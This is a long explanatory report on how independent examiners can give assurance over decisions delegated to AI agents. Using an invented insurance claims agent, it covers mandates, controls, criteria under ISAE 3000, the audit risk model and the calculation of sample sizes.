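# Independent assurance over decisions delegated to machines: authorisation, control, effectiveness and safety

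## Delegated machine decisions and what independent assurance means

A delegated machine decision is one that an organisation lets a computer system make with little or no human review of the individual case, such as whether to approve a loan or settle an insurance claim. Organisations have automated simple rules for decades. Systems built on large language models can also read untidy documents, choose their own next step and operate other software, so organisations now give them work that used to need a clerk's judgement. Independent assurance is an examination in which someone who neither built nor runs the system tests what the organisation claims about it and reports a conclusion to people who depend on those claims.

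Much of the current debate comes from finance. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, proposed twelve sound practices for adopting AI. The limits of human review at scale shaped its advice on oversight, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. By October the FSB wanted firms to set risk-based triggers for when an AI agent (a system that plans steps and carries them out with software tools) must seek a person's approval, as The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reported. According to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, the draft practices come down to whether a firm can show what an agent was allowed to do, which data and tools it used, where it needed approval,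 what it did and what record remains.

### Advising, deciding and acting

A system advises when a person makes the decision and is free to reject the system's proposal. It decides within limits when its answer stands without anyone's approval, in cases within boundaries the organisation set beforehand. It acts when it also changes something in the world, such as by moving money or sending a letter with legal effect.

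Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the FSB, imagines one model in three jobs: drafting internal research summaries, recommending credit decisions to a human underwriter, and executing treasury payments. The Dubai company proposes grading systems by the authority they hold and the harm they could do, regardless of what the vendor calls them. It has a commercial interest in the subject, but the argument holds up without it, because a bad payment has already left the bank by the time someone finds the error, while a bad summary only wastes a reader's time.

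Examining the model alone is therefore not enough. A delegated decision system is one that an organisation has authorised to decide or act. It consists of the model and its instructions, memory, tools, permissions, data and human decision points. The mandate is the recorded statement of what the system may do, within what limits and on whose authority.

A system introduced to give advice can end up making decisions without anyone formally changing its role. A claims handler who receives 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has under two and a half minutes for each, and after agreeing with the last thousand will probably agree with the next. Certavixx Technologies warns of human oversight that still exists formally but has become routine approval. An examiner who finds this pattern should treat the system as making the decisions, even if the procedure manual describes it as advisory.

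In insurance, AI agents already scan claims documents, detect fraud and flag chances to recover money, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* (2026). Letting them make claims decisions is more contentious, as the title of Davis (2026), *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions*, indicates.

### An invented claims agent

Suppose a fictional British insurer, with fictional figures, has a claims agent that decides 400,000 claims a year and may pay or refuse up to £2,000 without asking a person. The agent reads the claimant's form, photographs and invoices, looks up the policy, decides, and then instructs the payment or sends the refusal. It therefore both makes and carries out about 1,100 decisions a day. If every claim were for £2,000, the agent would have authority over £800 million a year.

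The agent replaced human handlers. At 4,400 claims each per year, the insurer would need about 91 of them. If 12,000 claims a year depend on one clause about gradual water damage, a single handler who misunderstands the clause gets roughly 130 claims wrong in a year, and a colleague may well notice. If the agent misapplies the clause, it can get all 12,000 wrong, at 1,000 a month, with no colleague reading the clause differently. Errors by different handlers partly cancel out or show up as disagreement, which doesn't happen when the agent's errors all go in the same direction.

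Speed makes this worse, because a monthly quality check would come after the first thousand mistakes. Certavixx Technologies makes the general point that errors can spread through connected processes before people can intervene at a periodic review.

The agent may still make far fewer mistakes than the handlers did. Because it repeats the same mistake, one correction fixes every future case, whereas retraining 91 people is slow and never quite complete. But the insurer would still have to find and pay the customers it had already wrongly refused.

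### What an assurance engagement is

The managers who run the claims agent also write the board's reports on it, and they may have staked their budget on its success. The board cannot read 400,000 files. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government advisory body, identifies an information problem, which is evaluating the evidence reliably, and a communication problem, which is conveying that evidence at the right level to those who must decide whether to trust the system. It notes that financial reporting faced similar problems earlier.

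In a financial audit, an accountant independent of a company's managers examines the accounts they have prepared. The auditor checks the records behind the figures, tests a selection of transactions, seeks confirmation from outsiders such as banks, and gives a written opinion on whether the accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to change a reader's decisions. Investors rely on that opinion because managers have reasons to make the figures look better than they are, and investors cannot inspect the ledgers. The auditor has seen the evidence, works to a public standard, and can lose money, reputation and the right to practise through careless work. The opinion covers only the accounts, not whether the company is well run or its shares are a good buy.

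For matters other than historical financial statements, accountants work to ISAE 3000, an International Standard on Assurance Engagements. ISAE 3000 defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner gathers sufficient appropriate evidence to express a conclusion that will raise the confidence of people other than the party responsible for the subject. The current revision dates from December 2013, and proposals for examining AI developers, such as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), cite it. In April 2026, New Zealand's External Reporting Board issued a national version, *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (New Zealand) 3000* (2026), which conforms to the international text and marks its local additions.

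Every engagement therefore has at least three parties. The responsible party is the organisation answerable for the subject of the examination, here the insurer. The claims agent cannot fill this role, because nobody can hold software to account. The intended users are the people the report is for, here the insurer's board, its regulator and perhaps its policyholders. The examiner cannot be the responsible party, an intended user or the party that commissions the work, though the responsible party may hire the examiner. The insurer may be one of the users but not the only one, because it would then only be reassuring itself. The users and the responsible party can belong to the same organisation, as when a supervisory board seeks assurance about information from the executives.

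The other elements are the subject matter, the criteria, the evidence and the written conclusion. For the claims agent, the subject matter might be its decisions during 2026. The criteria are the benchmarks for judging those decisions, beginning with the mandate. They must be suitable, which includes being relevant and complete. In an attestation engagement, the insurer measures its own agent against the criteria and states, for instance, that the agent kept to its mandate throughout the year. The examiner tests that statement. In a direct engagement, the examiner also does the measuring. Both end in a written report that identifies the criteria and summarises the work. A badge on the insurer's website would be enough only if customers could readily get the report it is based on.

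The examiner can offer two levels of confidence. For the higher one, reasonable assurance, the examiner makes the risk of wrongly giving a clean conclusion acceptably low, then states a positive opinion that the agent complied with its mandate in all material respects. This is less than certainty because the examiner tests only a selection of claims, controls have inherent limits, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

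Limited assurance rests on less work. The examiner might question managers and compare refusal rates quarter by quarter, whereas reasonable assurance would probably require deciding a sample of claims afresh and testing the controls. The limited assurance conclusion is worded negatively, stating that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the agent breached its mandate. A hurried director could read the two conclusions as equivalent. The External Reporting Board requires a limited assurance report to state that its level of assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. The permitted range is wide, from just above a gain in confidence that is clearly more than inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance. Examiners do not ordinarily quantify the level, so a board that receives limited assurance has to read the summary of the work to judge how much assurance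 it has been given.

An examiner who cannot get enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not change the engagement to limited assurance for that reason. The examiner must instead qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw where the law allows it.

### Testing, monitoring, certification and regulation

Outside accountancy, people use "assurance" much more loosely. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) uses it to mean measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems, using methods from risk assessment to mathematical proof. *Mind the Gap*, a Stanford paper, uses the term to cover assessment, audit and certification. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) instead distinguish assurance from audit. They describe an audit as looking back at outcomes and finding fault, while assurance also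 covers the process, continues throughout the system's life and helps its makers improve it. They tried their method on a document-tagging tool and a housing-allocation tool.

ISAE 3000 places that line elsewhere, treating the auditing of accounts as one kind of assurance and advice to a client on improving a system as consulting. The distinction matters because an examiner who helps design the claims agent's controls will later be assessing their own work. Kim and colleagues want a third party in order to avoid conflicts of interest, so the accountants' narrower meaning of assurance arguably serves that aim better than theirs.

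The insurer's engineers might run the agent on 5,000 old claims and count its errors. An examiner could use the result as evidence after checking how the engineers chose the claims and who decided the correct answers. Without that check, the board has only the engineers' claim that the result is reliable.

Monitoring tracks refusal rates, payments near the limit and attempts to use a forbidden tool in the live system. The insurer is responsible for it, and it runs all day. Certavixx Technologies complains that firms commonly present monitoring dashboards as validation, and argues that automated measurements cannot continuously reproduce independent judgement. The company proposes keeping monitoring continuous, adding periodic independent examination, and reopening the earlier conclusion after a material change or incident. This seems right, because a dashboard shows only what its designers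 thought to measure.

Certification confirms that a product or organisation meets a published standard. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation manages its AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes such a certificate, which is evidence about how an organisation governs its systems, from an ISAE 3000 engagement, which assesses whether one system kept to its mandate. The fictional insurer could legitimately hold the certificate while its agent misapplied the water-damage clause every day. Certifiers may themselves need accreditation, which the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation describes as "checking the checkers".

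Regulators have the power to set binding rules, investigate and punish, which examiners do not. They can also make assurance more useful by writing requirements that an examiner can test. The UK government argues that shared benchmarks are needed because "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Much assurance remains voluntary for now. In June 2026 the EU postponed its main duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (2026) observes that this lengthens the period of voluntary assurance.

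### Authorised, controlled, effective, safe

Anyone who relies on the claims agent needs separate answers to four questions, because good answers to three do not imply a good answer to the fourth. Did someone with the power to delegate these decisions authorise the agent to make them? Could people and software stop or correct it, and did those controls work throughout the period? Were its decisions right? Is serious harm unlikely enough to be acceptable?

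An agent can be effective, controllable and safe but still act without authorisation. The board's mandate covers home contents claims, but in March an operations manager also connects the travel queue to clear a backlog. The agent decides travel claims accurately, staff can halt it and reverse its decisions, and nothing in the work could badly hurt anyone. It still has no authority to refuse travel claims, and the directors are carrying a risk they never accepted.

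Control can fail in a year when the results look fine. Since a software update in June, the insurer's emergency stop has been able to block new claims but not halt payments already in the queue. The agent happened to decide well, so nobody needed the stop or found the fault. Serious harm remains unlikely only because the agent handles small sums and has little other access. In a system with wider access, a faulty stop would usually mean failing on safety as well as control.

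The agent's decisions may be poor even when it stays within its mandate and the controls work. Suppose it wrongly refuses all 12,000 water-damage claims, which make up 3% of its caseload, when the board had agreed to tolerate an error rate of 1%. A review team checks every one of these refusals and pays each customer within a fortnight, before anyone suffers more than annoyance.

Finally, suppose the agent has proper authority and working controls, and gets 99.5% of claims right. Its 2,000 errors include a few refusals of emergency boiler repairs in January, some of them to frail people living alone. The appeals team reverses each refusal within two working days, which meets its target, but two days without heating can put a frail person in hospital. The error rate doesn't show this danger, and neither does the payment limit, since refusing a £400 claim can be as dangerous as refusing a £2,000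 one.

An overall score would hide failures like these. Certavixx Technologies argues that strength elsewhere cannot offset certain gaps in control, such as an untested emergency stop, and the same reasoning applies across the four questions. Under ISAE 3000, the External Reporting Board allows separate conclusions on separate aspects of a subject, each at its own level of assurance. The claims agent's examiner might give reasonable assurance that the agent kept to its mandate, where signed approvals and complete logs exist, but only limited assurance on safety, where much of the evidence concerns events that have not happened yet.

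## Deciding what is examined and against which criteria

### Why the model alone is the wrong thing to examine

Before anyone can answer those four questions, the examiner and the insurer have to agree what the answers will cover. Examining only the language model, which is the newest part of the claims agent and the hardest to understand, would miss other changes that affect the agent's decisions and the insurer's losses. If engineers raise the payment limit from £2,000 to £20,000, a single mistake by the same model can cost the insurer ten times as much. If they reword one instruction about missing receipts, refusals may jump even though the model hasn't changed.

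Errors caused by the agent's memory are harder to spot. Suppose the agent keeps notes on repair firms, and in March it wrongly records that a plumber's invoices are unreliable. By June it is refusing claims that rest on those invoices. If an examiner gives the June claims to a fresh copy of the model without the notes, the copy will approve them all.

Hemant Julka argues for a broader scope of assurance in *From Model Validation to Agentic Assurance*, a July 2026 working paper. Julka is the founder and chief executive of Certavixx Technologies, which sells AI governance services and filed the paper with the FSB. The paper starts from SR 26-2, the model risk guidance that US banking supervisors revised in April 2026. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the supervisors expect banks to govern through their wider risk management.

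Julka argues that agents are hard to validate because they plan, call tools, remember and act, so a failure may be an unauthorised payment where an older model would have produced a bad estimate. Others commonly attribute the difficulty to outputs that vary from run to run, which Julka rejects because banks have long validated models with probabilistic outputs. Julka's explanation seems better, since an examiner can deal with varying outputs by running more trials, but no number of trials on the model alone will uncover an incorrectly set payment permission.

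Julka would therefore make the whole delegated decision system the unit of assurance, meaning what the examiner's conclusion covers. The working paper calls this a "delegated decision-and-action system" and lists minimum questions about each part. These include which tools the agent may call and how often, what stays in its memory and who can alter it, where people approve or override decisions, and whether their oversight demonstrably works. Tests of the model remain useful for locating faults, alongside tests of the whole system and of the controls around it.

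The definition includes connections to other systems but sets no limit on how far to follow them. For the claims agent, a workable rule would be to include everything the insurer controls that can change a decision or its effect before it reaches the claimant. This would cover the policy database, the payment queue and the appeals team. It would exclude the insurer's bank and the model's developer, but the examiner would list them as dependencies.

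### How much work the system deserves

Julka scales the effort by five variables, which apply to the claims agent as follows.

| Variable | What it measures | The claims agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Materiality | Possible harm to finances, customers or legal rights | Up to £2,000 a claim, but a refusal can endanger health |
| Autonomy | How far it acts without prior human approval | Completely, up to the limit |
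| Reversibility | Whether anyone can stop, correct or compensate for an action | Staff can reverse a refusal; money paid to a fraudster may be gone |
| Connectivity | Access to important systems, data and other agents | Policy records, payments and outgoing letters |
| Velocity | How fast and how widely an error could spread | About 1,100 decisions a day |

Julka uses the variables to sort systems into four illustrative tiers: those that assist, those that recommend, those that take reversible actions within limits, and those whose actions are consequential or hard to reverse. The claims agent could fit either of the top two. Its payments are small and capped, but Julka's examples for the highest tier include payments and customer communications with legal effect, which would cover a refusal letter. The higher tier is the safer choice, but it comes with "dual control", under which a second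 party must approve an action. Applying that to every claim would defeat the purpose of the agent, so the insurer would have to argue for a narrower version, perhaps covering only refusals of emergency repairs. Julka gives no formula for combining the variables and no data on whether they predict losses, so two examiners could place the same system in different tiers.

The proposal is firmer about its red lines, which are gaps in control that a high overall score cannot excuse. A system crosses a red line if, for example, it has unrestricted access to payments, can change its own permissions without authorised control, or leaves no audit trail linking each action to the system. Other red lines include the untested emergency stop, operating outside the approved purpose, and running on a supplier's model that can change without notice.

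Such a list is useful because an average score can hide a failed control. If an examiner scores ten controls from 0 to 10, and nine get 9 while the emergency stop gets 0, the average is 8.1. One response Julka permits to a breach is for a senior executive to accept the risk explicitly, within regulatory limits. That may be a legitimate business decision, but the emergency stop still doesn't work, so the examiner should report the breach even if an executive has accepted the risk.

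### Making "the agent treats claimants fairly" testable

Suppose the insurer's managers want the examiner to confirm that "the agent treats claimants fairly". Under ISAE 3000, vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria. The managers' sentence needs work on all five characteristics of suitable criteria listed in the External Reporting Board's edition of the standard: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability.

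Relevant criteria produce information that helps the intended users make decisions. The insurer's board must decide whether the agent should keep its power to refuse claims. Wrongful refusals are relevant to that decision, especially if they fall mainly on one group of customers. Polite letters are also a kind of fair treatment, but they have no bearing on it. A first rewrite of the criterion might be "The agent does not wrongly refuse older claimants more often than younger ones."

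An agent would pass if it wrongly refused a tenth of valid claims at every age, or if it paid older claimants £100 on claims worth £900. Complete criteria omit nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect the users' decisions, so the sentence must limit errors for everyone and count underpayments: "The agent rarely refuses or underpays valid claims, and does so no more often for older claimants." Disability and ethnicity also matter, but the insurer may hold no usable records of them, in which case the examiner should state that gap in the report.

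Criteria are reliable if different examiners get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. "Rarely", "older" and "valid" would still be too vague for that. The insurer could set the ceiling at 1% of valid claims, define older as 75 or over, ignore underpayments of £50 or less, and allow a gap of half a percentage point between the age groups. A claim could count as valid if two claims specialists who haven't seen the agent's decision agree that the policy covers it, with a third settling any disagreement.

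Neutrality, or freedom from bias, depends on details that look technical, such as the denominator of an error rate. If 320,000 of the 400,000 claims are valid and the agent wrongly refuses or underpays 4,000 of them, the error rate is 1.25% of valid claims, which fails, but 1% of all claims, which would pass. A manager could therefore choose the larger denominator after seeing the results and pass the agent without reporting anything false. Leaving out refusals that the appeals team later reversed would also understate the agent's error rate.

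Finally, directors have to understand the result, and whole numbers are easier to grasp than percentage points:

> During 2026 the agent wrongly refused, or underpaid by more than £50, at most 10 in every 1,000 valid claims, counting errors that staff later corrected. The rate for claimants aged 75 or over exceeded the rate for other claimants by at most 5 in every 1,000.

The definition of a valid claim would go alongside, since users need access to the criteria as well as the result.

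This is much narrower than "fairly", and the report must make that clear. ISAE 3000 permits an engagement on one aspect of a subject when suitable criteria exist only for that aspect. The examiner should also consider what the insurer has left out, since it may have offered contents claims for examination because its travel claims look worse. The original sentence would still be unsuitable for a limited assurance engagement, because a subject must be consistently measurable for either limited or reasonable assurance.

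An examiner may generally presume that criteria are suitable if they come from law, or from a recognised expert body that follows a transparent process and meets the users' needs. The examiner cannot presume this of the insurer's own criterion. The External Reporting Board considers it desirable for the intended users, or whoever commissions the work, to acknowledge that specially designed criteria suit their purposes. The insurer's board should do this for the claims agent before anyone sees a result, though the regulator may still want something different.

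### Process and outcomes

The fairness criterion concerns outcomes, but the insurer might prefer one about process, such as "engineers compare error rates across age groups before releasing each new version". Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article that draws on KPMG's audit approach, combines qualitative tests of how an organisation develops, governs and monitors a system with quantitative tests of what the system does.

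Process evidence is available before a system has a track record. It also helps with harms too rare to show up in a year's results, and with judging whether good figures came from sound work or luck. But people can follow a process and still miss the problem. If the engineers' test claims include no gradual water damage, the insurer meets the process criterion, yet all 12,000 of those claims can still go wrong. Outcome evidence would expose the error, provided that someone can establish the right answers. But it describes past results, and may no longer be a good guide once the engineers change the system.

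Compact uses a fictional lending system as an example. To judge its fairness, the auditor evaluates how the system defines and measures fairness, how it identifies and reduces bias, and how its design and development ensure diversity. A lender could satisfy the auditor on all three points and still turn down creditworthy applicants, so the criteria also need a threshold for outcomes.

The article also allows criteria to be adapted to each system and its stakeholders, which risks making auditors inconsistent. Its remedy includes adopting recognised frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42006, although the article acknowledges that ISO/IEC 42006 does not cover individual AI systems.

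### What the published standards cover

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation develops, provides or uses AI responsibly. A certifier can check whether the insurer has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and arranged to monitor its agent, but the standard does not set an acceptable rate of wrongful refusals.

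ISO/IEC 42006:2025 adds rules for certifiers. According to *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), from ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales, these cover skills, independence, confidentiality and process, and accreditation bodies can use them to assess certifiers. BSI (2025), the UK's national standards body, presented the standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but the concern is reasonable given its observation that AI developers provide many of the assurance services on offer in the UK. Even more competent certifiers will still examine only the management system. Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of tech policy, warned against assuming that ISO/IEC 42006 covers every kind of AI audit.

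Europe's first harmonised standard under the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, has a similar focus. It sets requirements for the quality management system of organisations that provide AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the European standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October. Once the European Commission finds that a harmonised standard accurately reflects the law and has it listed in the EU's Official Journal, organisations that follow it benefit from a presumption of conformity, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

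EN 18286 gives providers of high-risk systems a clearer way to show compliance, but it gives examiners no test of whether a claims decision was right. The statement in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything" is therefore too strong. Draft standards on risk management and logging went out for comment in May 2026, and a logging standard could at least improve the records that examiners work from.

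The auditing standard setters have not filled the gap either. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes ISAE 3000 and could add a standard for AI engagements. The nearest item in its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026), updated in March, is to gather information about assurance on other specific subjects. That item gives the digital tagging of company reports as its example and does not mention AI. The board's AI work instead concerns auditors' own methods. The IAASB (2026) gathered views from more than 240 people on how AI and other technologies affect audit and assurance engagements, and its *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) opens with a commitment to encourage appropriate technology in engagements.

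In the United States, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) is revising its general standards for attestation. The AICPA says its draft updates the baseline and adds two sections on sustainability. It is also consulting until 15 January 2027 on new criteria for SOC 2 reports, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). In a SOC 2 report, an accountant evaluates controls over an organisation's information systems.

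A new AICPA certification for AI systems and agents comes closer to covering the claims agent. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the institute developed it with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and is now piloting it, with a full launch expected in early 2027. The partners call it the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from such systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). However, business risk and fair treatment can diverge, because a wrongly refused claimant who never complains may cost the insurer nothing.

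### Four statements for the examiner to test

The insurer and its examiner therefore have to write most of the criteria themselves. Management's claims about the agent could read:

1. **Authorised.** For every claim the agent decided in 2026, a board-approved mandate in force that day covered the type of claim and the amount, up to £2,000.
2. **Controlled.** Throughout 2026, duty staff could halt both new decisions and queued payments within 15 minutes, and handlers corrected every confirmed error within five working days.
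3. **Effective.** At most 10 in every 1,000 of the agent's decisions in 2026 were wrong in the judgement of the claims specialists, counting wrongful payments as well as refusals, and the agent met both limits in the fairness criterion.
4. **Safe.** With the permissions and controls in place on 31 December 2026, the chance that the agent's decisions or actions will cause a death or life-threatening injury during 2027 is below 1 in 100.

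The figures are invented, and the board should agree its own before testing starts. The statements also allow for different amounts of failure. The insurer could make 4,000 wrong decisions and stay within the overall error limit, but a single travel claim outside the mandate would make the authorisation statement false. The examiner judges whether one such claim is material, and should discuss this with the board in advance.

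The safety statement is the hardest to test because it concerns the future, for which ISAE 3000 leads examiners to expect less objective evidence. A year without a death would barely support the statement, because even if the true annual chance of a death were 1 in 10, ten times the limit, nine years in ten would pass without one. The examiner would therefore have to test the reasoning and evidence behind management's estimate.

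An examiner who discovers partway through the work that a criterion is unsuitable must consider withdrawing and cannot give an unmodified conclusion, so it is better to argue over the wording at the start.

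## Methods of financial audit that carry over

Auditors routinely reach conclusions about millions of transactions after examining a few hundred, and much of their method also works on machine decisions. The method comes from the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the IAASB writes and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, adapts for British use. The ISAs govern audits of accounts, so the claims agent's examiner, who works under ISAE 3000, would borrow from them where they fit.

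In August, the IAASB (2026) proposed new versions of the standards on evidence, responses to risk and analytical procedures, with comments due by 15 December. The board kept to general principles instead of writing rules for particular technologies, which makes the standards easier to apply outside financial audit. The IAASB aims to finish them in late 2027.

### Risk assessment and the audit risk model

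An auditor starts by working out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. Cash in the bank is easy to verify, while the value of ageing stock depends on an estimate, so the auditor examines the stock more closely. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 315* (2020) covers fraud as well as error, and requires auditors to assess how prone an item is to misstatement separately from the risk that controls fail to prevent or detect it.

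The examiner of the claims agent would rank types of claim in the same way. A claim for a broken window with a glazier's invoice is simple, but one for gradual water damage depends on a disputed clause. The ranking should also account for fraud, because a dishonest repair firm could learn which invoices the agent pays without question. ICAEW's signs of high risk in automated systems include high decision volume, doubtful data, poor explainability and mistakes that are likely to cause harm.

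Some auditors put the assessment into a formula:

AR = IR × CR × DR

The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 200 (Revised June 2016)* (2022) defines the terms, which in plainer words are:

- **Audit risk (AR):** the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that are materially wrong.
- **Inherent risk (IR):** how susceptible an item is to material error before anyone considers the controls.
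- **Control risk (CR):** the risk that the organisation's controls will not prevent a material error, or detect and correct it in time.
- **Detection risk (DR):** the risk that the auditor's own tests miss a material error.

The organisation's inherent and control risks exist whether or not anyone audits it. The auditor can change only detection risk, by doing more or better work.

Suppose the examiner will accept an audit risk of 5%. To be cautious, the examiner sets inherent risk at 100%, which assumes that the agent would exceed the tolerable error rate if nobody checked it. The insurer's staff review refusals every week, and after testing that review the examiner judges that it would miss a material problem half the time. The examiner can then allow a detection risk of 0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.5), or 10%. If the weekly review caught no material problems, the examiner could allow only 5%.

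The 50% is an informed opinion, and the FRC describes risk assessment as a matter of judgement rather than precise measurement, but multiplying the risks still matters. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, a 2023 study of seven large firms, illustrates the firms' general approach with an auditor who needs 90% confidence and adds 60% from controls to 30% from testing individual items. Under the risk model, however, the remaining risk is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%, so the auditor has only 72% confidence. To reach 90%, the item tests would have to supply 75%.

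### Materiality

Errors are material if they could, alone or together, change a reader's decisions. Auditors set a monetary threshold for the accounts as a whole. They generally use a lower threshold, called performance materiality, for individual tests because small errors add up and some go undetected.

The insurer's board has already set the threshold for the agent's effectiveness at 10 wrong decisions in every 1,000, or 4,000 a year. An examiner who wanted a similar margin could test against 7.5 in 1,000.

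A monetary threshold would not be enough. Even if all 4,000 errors were for the full £2,000, they would total £8 million, which the auditor of a large insurer's accounts might reasonably consider immaterial but the claimants would not. The FRC tells auditors to consider the nature of an error as well as its size, and the claims examiner will need to give nature much more weight. One unauthorised travel claim might be material to the statement about authority, even though one wrongly priced carpet would not be material to any statement. In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Richard Jackson of the accounting firm EY similarly contrasts the precision people need from an AI that books a holiday with what they need from one that performs heart surgery.

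### Testing controls

To test a control over payments, an auditor might select some payments and check that an authorised person approved each one before it was made. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 330 (Revised July 2017) (Updated September 2025)* (2025) does not let auditors rely only on what staff tell them. They must find out how the control operated at the relevant times, how consistently it was applied, and who or what applied it.

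The insurer's £2,000 limit is a control of this kind. The examiner could submit a claim for £2,001 to a copy of the live system, inspect what happened to real claims above £2,000, and find out who could change the limit.

The FRC also warns that finding no errors in the accounts is not evidence that the controls work. The insurer's faulty emergency stop went unnoticed in this way.

Some of the auditor's shortcuts are riskier when machines make the decisions. Auditors may rely on an earlier year's test of an unchanged control, provided they retest it at least every third audit, but an agent's model and instructions may change several times a year. Auditors also tend to test automated controls lightly, because conventional software does the same thing every time. That reasoning no longer holds if the insurer uses a second language model to screen refusals. The IAASB's draft includes guidance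 on how emerging technology affects the consistency of automated controls, according to the AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's auditing standard setter.

Under the same draft, auditors could rely on tests of controls alone for some lower-risk items. The claims examiner should not do the same, because the agent could misread the water-damage clause even if every control worked.

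### Testing individual decisions

An auditor who doubts the sales figure takes individual sales from the ledger and looks for the order, the delivery note and the customer's payment. The examiner likewise takes a claim that the claims agent has decided and compares the decision with the claims specialists' independent answer.

The examiner first has to establish that the list of claims is complete, by matching the agent's log against claims received, payments made and letters sent. The examiner should then select claims at random. The FRC's reviewers found audit teams that had recorded a sample as random after picking it "haphazardly", meaning without a structured method. Haphazard selection carries a greater risk of bias.

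If the photographs for a selected claim are missing and the examiner cannot check the decision any other way, the examiner counts it as an error. This rule comes from the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)* (2025), the standard on sampling, and it stops an insurer from benefiting from its own poor records.

Software also allows a test that would be hard to run on people. ICAEW suggests checking a credit model for gender bias by resubmitting an application with only the applicant's gender changed. The claims examiner could change a claimant's age from 45 to 80 and see whether the decision changes. This test doesn't require knowing the right decision, but the agent may still infer age from other details in the file.

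ICAEW also argues that testing individual items may not establish whether a machine-learning system works correctly, and that examiners should then concentrate on controls. This is a reasonable concern about cases the system has not yet processed. It is less persuasive for last year's error rate, which an examiner can estimate from a sample without understanding the model.

### How many claims to test

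Suppose the agent gets a proportion p of its decisions wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen decision is right is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The examiner wants a clean sample to be unlikely if the agent is as bad as the tolerable error rate, so this chance must be no more than the chosen risk:

(1 − p)ⁿ = risk

n = ln(risk) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the examiner rounds n up. With p at 1% and the risk at 5%, n is −2.9957 ÷ −0.01005, or 298.1, so the examiner needs 299 claims. At a risk of 10%, the detection risk in the example above, the examiner needs 230. Relying on the weekly review therefore reduces the sample by 69 claims.

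| Tolerable error rate | Claims needed at 95% confidence | Claims needed at 90% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 45 |
| 1% | 299 | 230 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 460 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,302 |

The first row matches the AICPA's published sample sizes, as Patron Accounting (2026) reproduces them. The formula doesn't include the population size of 400,000, because the size of a large population has almost no effect on the sample size required.

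The "rule of three" is a shortcut for calculating the sample size. At 95% confidence, the examiner divides 3 by the tolerable error rate, so a rate of 1% requires 300 claims. Conversely, if n claims contain no errors, the error rate is probably below 3/n. The rule uses 3 because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for a small error rate p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

"95% confidence" means that an agent with a 1% error rate would fail this test 95 times in 100. The FRC's review describes it more loosely, as a 95% probability that the tested figure is not materially wrong. That probability would also depend on how likely a material error was before the test.

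The formula is valid only if errors in the sample are independent, so that each claim drawn has the same chance p of being wrong whatever the others show. Random selection from the whole of 2026 meets this condition for a conclusion about 2026, but taking 299 claims from one week in March would not. Applying the result to 2027 also requires the system to remain stable, but agents change. The formula also depends on the specialists' answers being correct.

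Auditors usually test controls on much smaller samples. The FRC found that the seven firms tested between 10 and 60 items for a control that operates several times a day. At 90% confidence, 10 items with no failures rule out only failure rates above about 21%, and 60 rule out those above about 4%. Samples of this size may be adequate when other audit work backs up the control, but they could not support a claim that the agent is wrong at most 1% of the time.

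### When an error turns up

If the specialists find one wrong decision among the 299, the sample's error rate is 0.33%, well inside the limit, but the examiner can no longer give the planned conclusion. The highest error rate consistent with the sample at 95% confidence rises from 1% to about 1.6%, and the examiner can be only about 80% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

If the examiner had planned to allow one error, the sample would have needed 473 claims. Two of the firms in the FRC's review make a similar allowance when testing controls, and increase the sample from 25 items to 40.

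The FRC permits auditors to extend a sample after a disappointing result. But if the examiner tests 299 claims, finds an error and only then extends the sample to 473, the agent has had two chances to pass. The risk of passing an agent with a 1% error rate rises from 5% to about 7.6%. The examiner should therefore decide on any second stage in advance and enlarge the samples to compensate.

Allowing for some errors in the sample is usually wise. An agent with an error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 claims without an error, so a test that allows none would fail most agents of that quality.

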